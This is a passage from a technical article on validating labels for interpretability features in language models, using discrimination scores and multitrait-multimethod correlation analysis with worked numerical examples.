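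A detection score can't reveal a collision because it never compares the feature with other features. McCann proves this for the extreme case, in which two features have the same label and fire on the same test passages, and so must get the same score. Collisions between features that can be told apart are more worrying. Suppose one feature fires on sarcastic film reviews and another on sarcastic comments about politics, and both are labeled "sarcasm". Random passages are rarely sarcastic, so a judge could easily separate them from the passages that either feature fires on, and both labels could score 0.95.

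The argument is weaker for common concepts. Most passages contain a plural noun, so a feature that fires on plural nouns only in algebra will not fire on many random passages that contain them. The label "plural nouns" will then score lower in an ordinary detection test. "Plural nouns" is McCann's main example, but collisions between labels for rare concepts are probably harder to catch.

McCann's remedy, the test with pairs of passages, produces a *discrimination score*. It compares each feature $f$ with the $k$ other features whose firing overlaps most with its own, and averages the results over these neighbours:

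$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the judge's rating of how well the label of $f$ fits a passage. Only $f$ fires on $t^+$, and only its neighbour $g$ fires on $t^-$. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge compares 32 pairs per feature. The formula counts a pair as a failure if the judge gives both passages the same rating, as it often should when a label fits both. Ties should count as half instead, so that a label that can't separate the features scores 0.5, as McCann intends.

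He expects collisions to be at least as common among model-written labels but hasn't measured them. The human labels averaged three words, whereas an explainer may write a whole sentence. Longer labels with the same meaning are less likely to match word for word, so counting exact duplicates could miss most collisions, a problem the discrimination score doesn't have.

### Separating trait from method with a model

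Campbell and Fiske read their matrices by eye. Later researchers wrote each measurement as a sum of a trait, a method and an error:

$$x_{tm}=\lambda_{tm}T_t+\gamma_{tm}M_m+e_{tm}$$

Here $x_{tm}$ is the measurement of trait $t$ by method $m$, $T_t$ is the trait itself, $M_m$ is whatever the method adds to all its measurements, and $e_{tm}$ is the error. All the variables except the error are scaled to have a variance of 1, and traits and methods don't correlate with each other. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are how much the measurement depends on the trait and the method, respectively.

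Suppose every $\lambda$ is 0.7 and every $\gamma$ is 0.5, the traits correlate at 0.2, and the methods are independent. Then 49% of the variance in each measurement comes from the trait, 25% from the method and 26% from error. Measurements of the same trait by two methods correlate at 0.7² = 0.49. Measurements of two traits correlate at 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.35 if they use the same method, and at 0.10 if they use different methods. Researchers estimate the weights from correlations like these.

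Three traits and two methods aren't enough to estimate this model. It has 16 unknowns (12 weights, three correlations between traits and one between methods), but the matrix contains only 15 correlations between different measurements. Adding a probe as a third method would raise the number of correlations to 36 and the number of unknowns to only 24, so it would help with estimation as well as interpretation.

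Even with enough correlations, this model can't always be estimated. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that estimation often fails or produces impossible results, such as negative variances, even on simulated data that fit the model. Some researchers assume the methods are uncorrelated, some leave out one method, and others treat method variance as correlated errors. Experts haven't agreed on which approach is best.

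Marsh and colleagues propose returning to the original criteria with better statistics. Researchers measure each combination of trait and method with several items, estimate the correlations without measurement error, and then test whether the correlations differ by more than chance would explain. They used data from 18,047 eighth-grade students on five traits, including self-concept and achievement, in five subjects such as mathematics and biology. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average, different traits in the same subject at 0.39, and different traits in different subjects at 0.15. Achievement was the exception, with scores in different subjects correlating at 0.68 to 0.82, so the tests hardly separated ability in physics from ability in biology.

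Applying this to features would require several items per cell. For human ratings, each rater could be an item. For activations, the items could be matching features from SAEs trained with different random seeds, which would also show how much the result depends on the particular dictionary.

### Correlated concepts, few methods and no cut-offs

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for feature labels. Klotz and colleagues may have come closest when they matched image features to annotated attributes. A complete matrix would be hard to build and to read for several practical reasons.

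The most obvious difficulty is that related concepts occur together. Sarcastic remarks are usually negative, so even a perfect sarcasm feature would correlate with ratings of negative tone. Campbell and Fiske found the same difficulty in one of their best data sets, on trainee clinical psychologists. The trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were. This was slightly higher than the correlation between self-ratings and teammates' ratings for either trait.

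Choosing passages that separate the concepts works better than comparing correlations on ordinary text. A researcher could collect equal numbers of sarcastic complaints, sincere complaints, affectionate teasing and sincere praise. Sarcasm and negative tone are unrelated in this set, so a feature that responds only to sarcasm should barely correlate with negative tone. Klotz and colleagues took this approach further by creating pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and checking whether the matching feature changes. Such sets are unlike natural data, so an auditor would also want the results from ordinary text.

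Even a successful test distinguishes the feature only from the concepts in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske compare this to the impossibility of proving that something doesn't exist. A feature that the test distinguishes from negative tone and food might still be a feature for exaggeration. The best rival concepts to include are those suggested by passages on which the feature fires unexpectedly.

Campbell and Fiske considered convergence between two clearly different methods enough, so a shortage of independent methods is less of a problem than it may seem. Activations and human annotation qualify as two such methods. It is harder to know what to conclude when methods disagree, since they may each be measuring a different thing correctly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out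 the words behind a single prediction. One test keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and another deletes them and checks whether it changes. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for a model to call it negative. An explanation that picks out "terrible" passes the first test, because that word alone still produces the prediction, and fails the second, because "awful" is still there. Both results are correct, but the first tests the claim that "terrible" is enough for the prediction, and the second tests the claim that it is necessary. Researchers who build a matrix for label scores therefore have to decide in advance which tests measure the same property.

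There is also no fixed threshold that a label has to meet, though some fields use one. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), which validates a questionnaire, requires the *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* to be below 0.85. This ratio divides the average correlation between measures of two different traits by the typical correlation between measures of the same trait. In the invented matrix, the four correlations between a measure of sarcasm and a measure of negative tone average 0.39. The same-trait correlations are 0.45 and 0.65, and the square root of their product is 0.54. The ratio is 0.72, so the sarcasm label would pass easily, because averaging obscures the one correlation that matters.
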